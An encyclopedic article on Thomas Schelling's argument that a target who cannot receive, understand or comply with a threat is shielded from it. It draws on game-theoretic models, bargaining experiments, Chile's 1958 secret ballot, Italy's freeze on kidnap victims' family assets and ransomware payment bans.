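# Schelling's unreachable target: how being unable to receive a threat protects against it

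## Schelling's argument that a threat must reach its target

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who used game theory to study bargaining, extortion and nuclear deterrence. He shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2005. In his early work he argued that a threat has no effect unless somebody receives it, understands what it demands and can comply. An unreachable target is a party who cannot do one of these things. If others can see this, they may never threaten the target, because they know the threat would be wasted. Schelling therefore held that open lines of communication, good information and control of one's own money can each be a weakness when somebody is looking for a person to threaten, although people are ordinarily advised to maintain all three.

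Schelling developed the argument over ten years. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described how people bind themselves to threats and how a target can forestall them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) reprinted the essay and added chapters on communication and on the uses of apparent irrationality. Schelling then applied the same reasoning to states in "The Diplomacy of Violence" and "The Art of Commitment", the first two chapters of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

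### Threats, commitments and force

Schelling used the word "threat" more narrowly than everyday speech does, where any announcement of harm counts. He meant a declaration that one will do something if the other party does not comply, even though one would plainly prefer not to do it when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, since he has every reason to make the call.

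Once the target has refused, carrying out a threat in this narrow sense would hurt the threatener and gain him nothing, and the target knows this. The threatener therefore needs a commitment, a step taken beforehand that makes backing down either impossible or heavily penalized. Schelling illustrated commitment with a house sale. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

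A threat is a conditional commitment. The threatener can stake his reputation on carrying it out, hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out, or give up the power to do anything else, like a driver going too fast to stop. Such steps make the threat credible, meaning that the target believes the harm will follow. If the threat works, the threatener never has to carry it out, but if it fails, he is bound to an act he never wanted to perform. He therefore has a strong reason to consider, before he commits himself, whether this particular target will respond.

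In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished coercion, which gets someone to act by threatening harm they can avoid, from brute force, which takes what it wants. Coercion requires a target who can make decisions, so it cannot be used on floods or weeds as force can. In his example from unarmed combat, a few hard blows will disable a man, but getting him to walk to jail takes a hold that hurts when he resists and stops hurting when he moves along. The target has to know what the other side wants and believe that doing it will end or prevent the pain. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because if the target's suffering were the threatener's greatest pleasure, there would be nothing to bargain over.

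A target can block extortion at several points. Schelling suggested that a man might drug his brain, conspicuously isolate himself, have his assets legally impounded or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. Isolation keeps the threat from reaching him, and the drug keeps him from understanding it. If his assets are impounded or his hand is broken, he hears and understands the threat but cannot pay.

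### Targets who cannot receive the threat

Schelling's earliest case of a party out of reach concerns ordinary bargaining. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. Whoever makes the first final offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. He then supposed that the two must bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its writer once signed but stays unknown to the other until it arrives. Both may sign conflicting offers, and then neither gets a deal. If one of them cannot receive mail, and the other knows it, the one who cannot receive mail gains the advantage. No letter can deter him from committing himself, so the other knows that only his own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

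Schelling argued that a threat works only if it reaches its target. A parent who says "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" achieves nothing if the child is crying too loudly to hear, and Schelling remarked that children sometimes seem to know this. Children are also good at not catching a parent's warning glance, because a parent who sees that the child has noticed it is then obliged to punish disobedience. A motorist likewise benefits from not looking at the policeman directing traffic, because the policeman has to ticket a driver who defies him but can let a merely stupid one go.

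For a threat to work, its target must learn the demand as well as the penalty. In another of Schelling's examples, a witness is held in custody, where no one can tell him what to say. He may guess that somebody would hurt him for the wrong testimony, but nobody can intimidate him into telling a particular false story because he does not know which one to tell.

People also make themselves unreachable on purpose. Schelling observed that a firm that passes its unpaid bills to a debt-collecting agency communicates with its debtors in only one direction. Its demands reach them, but the firm is not there to hear their pleas or threats. Here the unreachable party is the one applying the pressure, so weak parties are not the only ones who can use the tactic.

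Schelling's largest examples are riots. A mob can threaten local policemen without a word, because the policemen will still be living among its members when the trouble is over. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent federal troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce the desegregation of a school. Schelling writes that they "may have enjoyed some immunity" to such pressure because they were unfamiliar with the town's hints and understandings. He says state troops likewise put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed. These cases are weaker evidence than the crying child because outside troops also go home afterwards, which leaves the mob fewer chances to carry out a threat even if the soldiers understood it perfectly. Schelling mentions both this advantage and the difficulty of communication, and neither riot separates their effects.

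Schelling took the reverse case, in which a target comes within reach, from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, who governs in the Duke's absence, holds a prisoner whom he means to execute. He could torture the man first but has no reason to. Then the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo wants her and demands sex in exchange for sparing her brother. When she refuses, he threatens to have the brother tortured. As Schelling read the scene, Angelo still has no interest in torture for its own sake, but the possibility of it is now useful to him because someone who cares about the prisoner can hear the threat. The sister would have been better off if she had never made herself known, or if she could have disappeared into a crowd before Angelo spoke.

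### Targets who cannot understand the threat

A threat can reach its target and still fail because the target cannot understand it. Schelling noted that the prospect of mutual destruction cannot deter an opponent too unintelligent to comprehend it. Four years later he suggested that people cultivate this condition. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often adopt, by design or by instinct, attitudes that make them hard to discipline, including "a cultivated inability to hear or to comprehend". This account, which he acknowledged was secondhand, illustrates the idea but does little to establish it.

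His political example is Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister whose country nationalised the British-controlled Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. British and American diplomats tried to make him see what would happen to Iran if he did not give way. According to reports Schelling repeated, Mossadegh wore pyjamas and wept, and the diplomats could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling compared the task to threatening a new puppy. He concluded that against someone who cannot hear, understand or control himself, "the threat cannot work and you very likely will not even make ...".

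The Mossadegh story supports only one of the two claims in that sentence. The diplomats did deliver their message, so the story shows that pressure failed, but not that anyone decided it wasn't worth applying. Some of what they told him was also closer to a warning than to a threat in Schelling's sense, since refusing to rescue Iran from its difficulties might not have hurt the West much. It is also unclear from the reports whether Mossadegh failed to understand, pretended not to, or understood and refused.

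Refusing to give in to a threat is different from being unable to receive it, although Schelling often put the two side by side. He asked what makes "dogs, idiots, small children, fanatics and martyrs immune to threats". A dog cannot understand the terms of a threat, while a martyr understands them and refuses to comply. A threatener has reason to try a heavier penalty on a stubborn person, who may then give in, but no penalty will move someone who does not know that it depends on what they do.

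### Targets who cannot comply

Someone may hear and understand a demand but have no power to meet it. In negotiations this inability is often deliberate. Schelling described an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. However hard a seller presses him, the agent cannot offer more. In 1960 Schelling generalised the point, writing that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and to meet demands".

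A fixed agenda can offer similar protection. Suppose two governments are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one of them could get a better deal by threatening a purely punitive tariff on some third product. Schelling wrote that if the other side's delegates have no instructions allowing them even to take notice of other goods, the threat has to wait for another occasion. He drew a general rule from the case: "The protection against extortion depends on refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate." Refusal can also keep a threat out of the negotiation, but only for as long as the person refusing holds firm.

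An agent who lacks the authority to change his instructions is safe only while the people who have that authority are also hard to reach. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, which only moves the negotiation to the third party. Inability can also be temporary. In Schelling's example, a robber who stops a rich man with no cash on him gets nothing unless he can take a hostage and wait for the money.

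Schelling wrote that a driver who bullies his way through a crossing is hoping that the other driver sees him, values his car or his limbs, and has control of the vehicle. The limiting case is a vehicle with no driver. Threatening damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", which in 1966 meant a vehicle with nothing aboard that could see or brake.

Whether a target can comply also depends on the demand. Almost anyone can obey an order to stay put, so lack of means protects mainly against demands for action, such as paying money, signing a document or withdrawing. Such actions take time, and Schelling pointed out that a threat with a deadline achieves nothing if the target cannot physically or administratively comply before the deadline passes. But a threatener may go ahead without knowing whether the target can comply. The United States began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965 to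 make it rein in the Vietcong, the insurgents fighting in the South. Schelling supposed that Washington did not know how much control North Vietnam had over them, and that the North Vietnamese might not have known either. This doubt did not prevent the bombing, so an inability to comply protects a target only if the other side can see it.

### What the threatener must know, and when

Schelling explicitly required that the threatener know the threat cannot get through. A threatener who wrongly believes that the target can hear him may commit himself, get no response and then have to carry out the threat, which harms both. Schelling therefore wanted soldiers facing a mob to be strangers and also to make it obvious that threats could not reach them. They should keep moving, catch no one's eye, show no reaction to jeers and act as though they could not tell one rioter from another.

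The other condition is that the threatener must learn of the obstacle before he commits himself. He first binds himself, then tells the target, waits for the target's choice, and finally either stops or does the harm. Schelling explained in a note that the binding changes the threatener's incentives. The message that follows is in effect a warning about something already settled. A target who becomes unreachable after the threatener has committed himself prevents nothing and loses the chance to comply. Schelling wrote that it does no good to be disbelieving or "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat".

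The two conditions explain why Schelling rated real ignorance above feigned ignorance. It is generally easier to prove something true than something false, and a threatener who suspects pretence can test for it. A person who truly does not understand has nothing to fake. Deliberately creating a real incapacity is different from pretending to have one, and it need not be done in secret. By Schelling's reasoning, a target who openly destroys the communication channel, obviously to avoid threats, may still deter them, because threats can no longer get through, whatever the target's motive.

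Real ignorance is also more dangerous than pretended ignorance if the threatener does not notice it. Someone who is only pretending not to hear can still give in once the threatener is committed, which is a defeat but avoids the harm. Someone who really cannot hear the threat cannot give in to it, and in Schelling's words "both sides lose". He added that after a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo the commitment but may be unable to work together to do it. A target cut off from all messages is less able than most to help undo it.

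The Korean War comes close to a real example of a threat failing to reach its target. In 1950, as American-led forces advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea. Schelling, drawing on research by the China scholar Allen Whiting, could not say whether the Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or did not believe it. They kept advancing with their forces badly exposed, and China attacked. Schelling thought that leaving their forces so exposed was the one thing the Americans would not have done had they received the warning correctly. China may have been partly to blame, because it moved its troops in secretly. This puzzled Schelling, since an early and conspicuous entry might have stopped the advance without a second war.

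### Force against an unreachable target

Even a target who meets both conditions is safe only from coercion. As Schelling put it, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", so being unreachable protects a target most when the threatener wants something only the target can supply, such as a vote, testimony or a signature. It gives little protection when the threatener can take what he wants, or can remove the target and deal with a successor.

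Mossadegh's career ended in the second way, when a coup overthrew him on 19 August 1953. A CIA historian described the coup as "carried out under CIA direction as an act of US foreign policy", in an internal history from the 1970s quoted in *CIA documents acknowledge its role in Iran's 1953 coup* (2013). The records and maps in the National Security Archive's *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (2013) show how it happened. In July Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA's man in Tehran, was calling for money to keep friendly members of parliament in place for a vote against the prime minister. On the day of the coup, paid demonstrators marched north through the capital, and forces loyal to the Shah gained control of some 24 tanks. They attacked Mossadegh's house from about four in the afternoon, and he escaped over a garden wall before they destroyed it. The National Security Archive notes that the division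 of responsibility between Iranians and foreigners is still disputed. The plan needed cooperation from members of parliament, officers and hired crowds, but it never depended on Mossadegh's understanding a demand or agreeing to one.

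## When it pays not to receive the message: models and laboratory tests

### A threat that may not arrive

Schelling mostly discussed targets whom a threat either reaches or cannot reach, but many real messages get through only some of the time. The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate when a target who might not receive a threat is safe.

Suppose that complying with a demand costs the target 4 and gives the threatener 4, while the punishment costs the target 10 and the threatener 3. The threat arrives with probability r, which both sides know. The threatener has committed himself to punish any failure to comply, even by a target who never got the message. A target who does get it will comply, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. The threatener therefore gains 4 with probability r and loses 3 with probability 1 − r, so threatening pays only if

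4r > 3(1 − r), that is, if r > 3/7 (about 0.43).

When the threat is certain to arrive (r = 1), the target complies and loses 4. At r = 0.5, the threatener still expects a small profit, so he makes the threat. The target then loses 4 if it arrives and 10 if it does not, an average of 7. At r = 0.4, the threatener expects a loss, so he makes no threat and the target loses nothing. Becoming harder to reach therefore helps the target only once r falls to the threshold of 3/7. Until then, lowering r increases the target's average loss, which peaks at about 7.4 just above the threshold.

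As Schelling warned, a target who secretly becomes completely unreachable does worst. The threatener still believes that r is 1, so he goes ahead with the threat, and the target loses 10.

The threshold also depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing. If he loses c, he will threaten whenever r is greater than c/(4 + c). With a loss of 1 instead of 3, the threshold drops from 0.43 to 0.2, and with a loss of 0.1 it drops to about 0.02. A larger prize also lowers the threshold. If compliance were worth 12 to the threatener and c were still 3, he would threaten at any r above 0.2. Being hard to reach therefore gives little protection against someone who can punish at little loss to himself or who stands to gain a great deal.

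All this assumes that the threatener must punish people who never heard him. If he could check afterwards whether the message had arrived, he could commit himself to punishing only those who heard it and refused. He would then lose nothing when a message failed to arrive, and he would threaten at any r above zero. The target would lose nothing in that case either, so her average loss would be 4r, and every reduction in r would help her a little.

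### Bargaining without seeing the other side's claim

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, studied a bargaining game in which a player can choose whether to be reachable. Two players claim shares of 100 points in whole numbers. One player, here called the claimant, claims first, and the other, the responder, claims second. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

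Suppose the responder sees the claim before making her own. If the claimant claims 99, she can claim 1 and get it, or claim more and get nothing, so she will claim 1 if she cares only about points. If he claims 100, she gets nothing whatever she does. A claimant who expects her to reason this way will claim 99 or 100, so the responder ends up with at most 1 point.

Now suppose that, before the claimant moves, the responder can irrevocably decide not to see his claim, and that he learns of her decision. He can no longer make her adapt to his claim. Each has to guess what the other will ask for, and any pair of claims adding up to exactly 100, whether 80–20 or 50–50, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own claim. Poulsen and Roos assumed that the players would settle on 50 each because an equal split is the obvious choice, and the responder's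 gain from 1 point to 50 depends on that assumption. One of their reviewers pointed out that, even without it, refusing to look is at least as good as looking as long as the responder can expect 1 point or more when neither sees the other's claim.

Refusing to look at the claimant's demand gains the other player nothing if he cannot see that she has refused. He makes the same claim whether or not she looks, so she may as well look and fit her own claim to his. He expects her to look, so he asks for 99 or 100. If she has secretly refused to look and asks for 50, the claims exceed 100 and both get nothing.

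A responder who visibly refuses to look is in the same position as Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive mail, except that she has chosen it. Poulsen and Roos call this strategic information avoidance, in which a player declines to learn what the other party has done in order to change what that party does. Once she has made this choice, she cannot look even if she wants to, so she is unable to respond.

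### What players did in the laboratory

Poulsen and Roos ran the game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. Each person kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. 100 points were worth about $3.60. There were four treatments. In one, the claimant knew whether the responder had refused to look at his claim. In another, she decided whether to look before he made his claim, but he did not learn her decision. In a third, she decided only after he had made his claim. In the last, she had no choice and always saw the claim.

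| Treatment | Responders who refused to look | Responder's average points after refusing | Responder's average points after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant sees the refusal | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Refusal hidden from claimant | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Decision made after the claim | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| Responder always sees the claim | – | – | 34.6 |

When claimants could see the refusal, under 40% of responders refused in the first round and over 85% did so towards the end. After a visible refusal, about nine in ten players on each side asked for exactly 50, so the assumption of an equal split was largely correct. Hidden refusals lost players points, as the theory predicts, because claimants still asked for about 60 on average while responders who had not looked asked for about 49, so their claims often clashed.

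Comparing whole treatments is safer than comparing responders who looked with those who refused, because the two groups may have differed and refusals were more common in later rounds, when everyone had more practice. Across all rounds, responders who could visibly refuse averaged about 42 points, against 34.6 for those who always saw the claim. The option to refuse was worth roughly 7 points, far less than the 49 in the theory.

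The gap arose because claimants asked for far less than 99 points, averaging 60 even when the responder always saw the claim. Large claims were risky because some responders deliberately asked for too much, leaving both players with nothing. About 22% did so when the claimant asked for 65, and 70% when he asked for 80. Their unwillingness to accept large claims restrained claimants, but each responder who rejected a claim also lost her own share. Responders who refused to look avoided many of these breakdowns. In the treatment with visible refusal, claimants earned about 46 points whether or not the responder looked, so responders who refused did better without leaving claimants worse off.

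Responders needed practice to learn that refusing information could help them. Poulsen and Roos found that a responder was more likely to refuse if refusing had paid well in earlier rounds. When refusal was hidden, most responders chose to look from the start. They apparently found it easier to see that information could help than that it could hurt. A person facing one serious extortion attempt may have no earlier rounds to learn from.

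Learning may also be slower in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which pairs of firms chose when to set their output. Committing early was always the better choice, yet a substantial share of players waited to see what the other firm did. One suggested explanation is that they also had to work out how output affected profits, whereas dividing 100 points is easy to understand.

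In a more recent experiment, *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed each pair of players two possible games. The players' interests coincided in both games, conflicted in both, or coincided in one and conflicted in the other. Each player then decided whether to find out, for free, which game they were playing, and the other player learned of that decision before the game began. Kandel and colleagues concluded that people recognised that choosing ignorance could make the other player more cooperative, and that their choices matched the predictions for rational players. The players were choosing whether to learn about the game, so the experiment supports the general value of visible ignorance more directly than the value of ignoring a demand.

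Neither experiment involved a threat in Schelling's sense. In the demand game, the claimant asks for a share and the rules destroy the money if the claims clash, so he never has to decide whether to hurt someone at a loss to himself. He also has to make some claim, whereas Schelling's argument is about when a threatener will leave the target alone. The Copenhagen players were anonymous strangers with a few dollars at stake in each round. A computer made their refusals binding and reported them truthfully, while someone hiding from a blackmailer has to find another way to make his refusal binding and show the blackmailer that it is real.

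### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

In the demand game, a responder either sees the claim exactly or does not see it at all. Other economists have asked what happens when she sees it slightly unreliably or has to pay to see it. They have mostly studied first-mover advantage, the gain from committing first when the other party sees the commitment and adapts to it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even a slight chance of error in what the second player sees removes this advantage.

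Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader presses or holds back, and a follower then yields or resists. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader presses | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader holds back, since that earns him 1 more than pressing whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, he does better by pressing. She then gets 2 if she yields and 1 if she resists, so she yields, and he gets 5.

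Suppose instead that the follower sees a signal that is right 99 times in 100. If she is sure that the leader will press, she will treat any signal to the contrary as an error and yield anyway. But a leader who knows she will yield regardless can hold back and get 6, so she cannot be sure that he will press. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for the leader to hold back and the follower to resist. The leader loses his advantage because the follower has no reason to heed the signal.

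Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. In one equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader presses 99% of the time. A signal that he has held back is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower has reason not to ignore it. She resists about half the time when she receives it, which is enough to keep the leader pressing. Turocy calculates that such an equilibrium exists whenever the signal is at least 75% accurate. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a related result for games with more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately persists when a little noise is added.

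Since theory allows both outcomes, Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students in Berlin. The signal was accurate 100% of the time in one version, 99% in another and 90% in a third. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds. With 99% accuracy, the number of leaders who pressed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 90% accuracy, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the signal. Across the noisy games, they resisted in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated that the leader had pressed.

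The noisier signal did make leaders more cautious at first, with fewer pressing in the first round than the 15 of 20 who did so when the signal was perfect. But they became less cautious as they learned that followers believed what they saw. A slightly unreliable channel is therefore likely to give a target little protection from someone experienced in making demands.

### When looking has a cost

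*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) models a follower who can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only if she pays to look. If she is already certain what he has done, she will not pay even a tiny amount to check, and if he knows she will not check, he cannot influence her by committing himself. The leader therefore loses his first-mover advantage however small the cost, unless he randomises and so gives her something to find out.

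The leader cannot always randomise in equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, considered rivals who can put any amount of effort into winning a prize, such as groups lobbying for a favourable law. The leader always has a single best level of effort, so he will not randomise, and any cost of looking destroys his advantage. They found that his advantage survives if the follower can pay to see the result of his effort instead, provided the cost is low enough. A long jumper who knows how hard a rival will try, for example, still has a reason to look because she does not know how far he will jump.

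Real people are also less certain about each other than the players in these models. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that the value of commitment returns if players are boundedly rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argued more generally that a follower nearly always has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. Looking at the leader's move is then worth something to her, and the leader can gain by making a commitment she can see. They cite a laboratory experiment by Morgan and Várdy (2004), in which first movers kept their advantage when looking cost little and lost it when looking cost a lot.

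Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also analysed a game close to the opening example, in which the follower sees the leader's choice with a known probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The players are two firms choosing how much to produce. If neither can see the other's choice, both choose ordinary output and earn 6 each. If the follower is sure to see the leader's choice, he commits to high output, she cuts her own, and he earns 7 while she earns 2. But if she expects ordinary output and misses the commitment, she does not cut back, and he earns only 4. He gains by departing from ordinary output only if 7p + 4(1 − p) > 6, which requires p to be above 2/3. Below 2/3, both firms stay with ordinary output and the follower still earns 6. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the leader randomises, and the follower earns about 3.3 on average if she sees his choice and 2.7 if she does not. Above 3/4, he always chooses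 high output.

As in the threat example, the first mover gives up once the chance of being seen is low enough. But the follower in this game never does worse than the 2 she would earn if she always saw the leader's choice. In the threat example, a target whom threats reach half the time does worse than one whom they always reach. Missing a commitment to high output cuts the follower's earnings from 2 to 1, while a target who misses a threat loses 10 instead of 4.

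## Historical records of targets who could not pay or could not prove they had complied

Some laws do for real targets what the computer did for players in the Copenhagen experiment. They stop a target from paying or from proving that she has obeyed, and anyone who knows the law knows that she can't. Schelling collected several such rules. Researchers have since studied what happened under two such laws, Chile's secret ballot and Italy's freeze on the assets of kidnap victims' families. Governments are now trying the idea against ransomware.

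### Schelling's legal examples

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentioned that England had once severely punished people who bought off pirates raiding the coast. He argued that a severe and certain penalty for paying, though it seems cruel, can protect a potential victim, because a pirate gains nothing by threatening someone who would rather suffer the raid than the punishment. Schelling gave no date for the law and no record of its effect on piracy, so the example only illustrates his reasoning.

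Schelling also repeated an unofficial report from the Korean War. According to the report, when the US Treasury blocked Communist Chinese assets, it knowingly blocked the money of some non-Communists too, so that nobody could extort it by threatening their relatives in China. Schelling added that people at risk might have done well to lobby for harsher penalties on moving their own funds, or even to let the authorities take them for Communist sympathisers for a while so that the Treasury would block their accounts.

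In a note to the 1956 essay, Schelling made his most drastic suggestion, a law confining all of a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping occurred. A kidnapper who cannot communicate with them cannot expect a ransom. Schelling called the idea "perhaps impractical". Another note lists devices already in everyday use. Banks fit time locks to their vaults, and some trucks carried a sign saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock system. The sign matters as much as the lock because a robber has to learn that the driver cannot help him before he threatens the driver.

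The secret ballot works differently, because a voter can do as she is told but cannot prove it. Anyone who punished her would do so without knowing how she voted, so she has no reason to obey a threat and nobody has reason to make one. Schelling stressed that secrecy has to be compulsory. If it were optional, a landlord could order his workers to show him their marked ballots and treat anyone who voted privately as disobedient. Compulsory secrecy also prevents voters from selling their votes, which some might prefer to do. It protects only individuals, so a landlord who can see how a village voted as a whole can still threaten the village.

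### When the blackmailer pays the fine

A penalty for paying makes compliance more expensive but still possible. In the earlier example, complying costs the target 4 and the threatened punishment costs her 10. If the law fines her 7 for complying, giving in would cost her 11, more than the punishment, so she refuses. Schelling saw that a blackmailer may be able to get round such a penalty.

If the blackmailer wants money, he can ask for less. She will pay any sum below 3, since that plus the fine comes to less than 10. In a note on blackmail, Schelling considered a blackmailer who cannot reduce his demand enough and offers to pay the victim's fine instead. The offer leaves her worse off, because he can now count on her giving in and so has a reason to make the threat.

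When the demand is for money, paying the fine amounts to the same thing as asking for less, because whatever he hands back comes out of what he takes. A fine of 10 or more then defeats every demand. The offer matters more when he wants something worth more to him than it costs her, such as a document or false testimony. Suppose her compliance still costs her 4 but is worth 12 to him. He can pay the whole fine of 7 and still gain 5, while she loses 4 instead of 10. To deter him, the fine would have to satisfy

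4 + F − 10 ≥ 12, that is, F ≥ 18.

The left-hand side is the least he must pay her to make giving in as good as refusing, and 12 is the most he would pay.

Such an offer does not work against a secret ballot, because a landlord who promised to cover any penalty would still not know how his worker had voted. An asset freeze is an intermediate case, because it blocks one source of money but leaves the family free to look for another.

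### Chile's secret ballot

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Many of its rural workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, argued that an employer who pays workers more than they could get elsewhere, and who can see how they vote, can threaten to take the extra away.

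Baland and Robinson tested this by comparing localities where many workers depended on landlords with localities where fewer did. They found that before the reform, the first group supported the right-wing parties traditionally associated with landowners much more strongly. After the reform, the difference disappeared completely.

Comparing localities strengthens this design, because a national swing away from the right would have lowered its vote in both groups and could have left the gap between them intact. Some other change confined to the estate districts, such as new organising among farm workers, might still have closed the gap.

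Land prices help narrow down the explanation. *The Political Value of Land* (2012), a follow-up by the same two economists, argued that a buyer of an estate was also buying influence over its workers' votes, so the price should fall once he could no longer check how they voted. Their weekly price series runs from August 1956 to December 1960, according to Bengtsson (2024). According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, the reform reduced land prices by about 26% in areas where these ties between landowners and workers predominated. A slow social change would be less likely to produce a fall around the date of the reform.

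Chile therefore offers good evidence that landlords lost control over votes when they could no longer verify them. It is less clear how much of that control had rested on threats, because Baland and Robinson write of votes that were "controlled and sold", and a secret ballot ends both practices. The reform also did not necessarily benefit every worker, since any landlord who had kept workers on partly for their votes now had less reason to employ them.

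### Italy's freeze on family assets

Italy tried to make ransoms impossible to pay. A law of 15 March 1991 provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their close families, a decision previously left to individual magistrates. It also restricted kidnapping insurance.

Kidnapping largely disappeared in the years after the 1991 law, but most of the decline came before it. Barbieri and Mete (2021) assembled a database from police records and published case reports for *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia. They counted 511 kidnappings for ransom across Italy from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year. From 1985 to 1994 there were 102, or about ten a year, and very few after that. Simply comparing the years before and after 1991 would therefore overstate the law's effect.

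Much else changed around the same time. The drug trade offered gangs easier money. Parliament withdrew prison privileges from convicted kidnappers who did not cooperate, and rival police forces began to coordinate their operations. At Luino, the authorities killed four men before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete argue that the 1991 law "in itself explains little" and give most weight to politics, since governing parties facing angry voters could no longer tolerate the crime.

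They also think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after the law. Families tried every way of paying they could find, and state agencies dealt covertly with intermediaries. Evidence of payments increased in the 1990s, perhaps because secret state funds had become harder to hide from the press. This weakens Italy as a test of Schelling's argument, because a kidnapper who expected a friend of the family or an official to find the money still had a target who could pay.

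The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows that freezing a family's money may not end a kidnapping already under way. A gang seized him in January 1988, and that August his family paid one billion lire, roughly a million euros in 2021 money. The kidnappers called it a first instalment. The magistrate who took over the investigation froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required him to. But the gang already held Casella and had little to lose by waiting to see whether the money could still be found. In June 1989 it was asking for five billion lire. Casella got away only in January 1990, after 743 days, when he freed himself from the stake his captors had tied him to.

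In a more formal test of how the freeze affected people already kidnapped, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) analysed 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*. They expected the law to shorten some kidnappings, because families and kidnappers might settle before the authorities heard of the crime and froze the money. They expected it to lengthen others, because families who missed that chance would need time to borrow secretly from friends.

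The durations after 1991 do seem to split into very short kidnappings and others of about 200 days on average, but the statistical results are less settled. In a model of how likely a kidnapping was to end on any given day, the law had no clear effect. When Detotto and colleagues added a long-run trend towards longer kidnappings, they estimated that the law roughly tripled that likelihood. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, so a result that depends on the choice of trend is weak evidence. They also report a significant increase in kidnappings of four days or less, but the estimated effect is effectively zero (about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸), and its standard error is about 70 times as large.

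Unreported kidnappings make the problem worse. Detotto and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only kidnappings the police learned of, and a family that pays within a day may never report the crime. If the law encouraged such payments, recorded kidnappings would fall faster than actual ones.

Their sample also leaves out 28 victims who died, so it cannot show whether the freeze led to more deaths. In the national data, Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the share of victims who died, apart from a brief spike in 1989, but there were few cases by the 1990s. Changes in sentencing also make the freeze's effect harder to isolate. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) reports that deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the extra punishment for murder. Deaths fell again when Italy increased the penalty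 for killing a hostage.

Supporters of blocking payments despite this danger argue that each ransom encourages further kidnappings. The 2012 paper cites an estimate by Brandt and Sandler, based on data on hostage-taking by terrorists, that every concession leads to two or three more abductions. Opponents answer that a ban punishes the victim instead of the criminal. A ban may protect people who have not yet been kidnapped, but someone already in captivity gains nothing from deterrence and may lose the best chance of release.

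### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data or systems until the organisation pays for the key. Many attackers also steal the data. North Carolina was the first US state to prohibit public bodies from paying, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*. The law also forbids them to communicate with the attackers and requires them to consult the state's technology department. In The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments*, Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, said the law takes the decision to pay "off the table".

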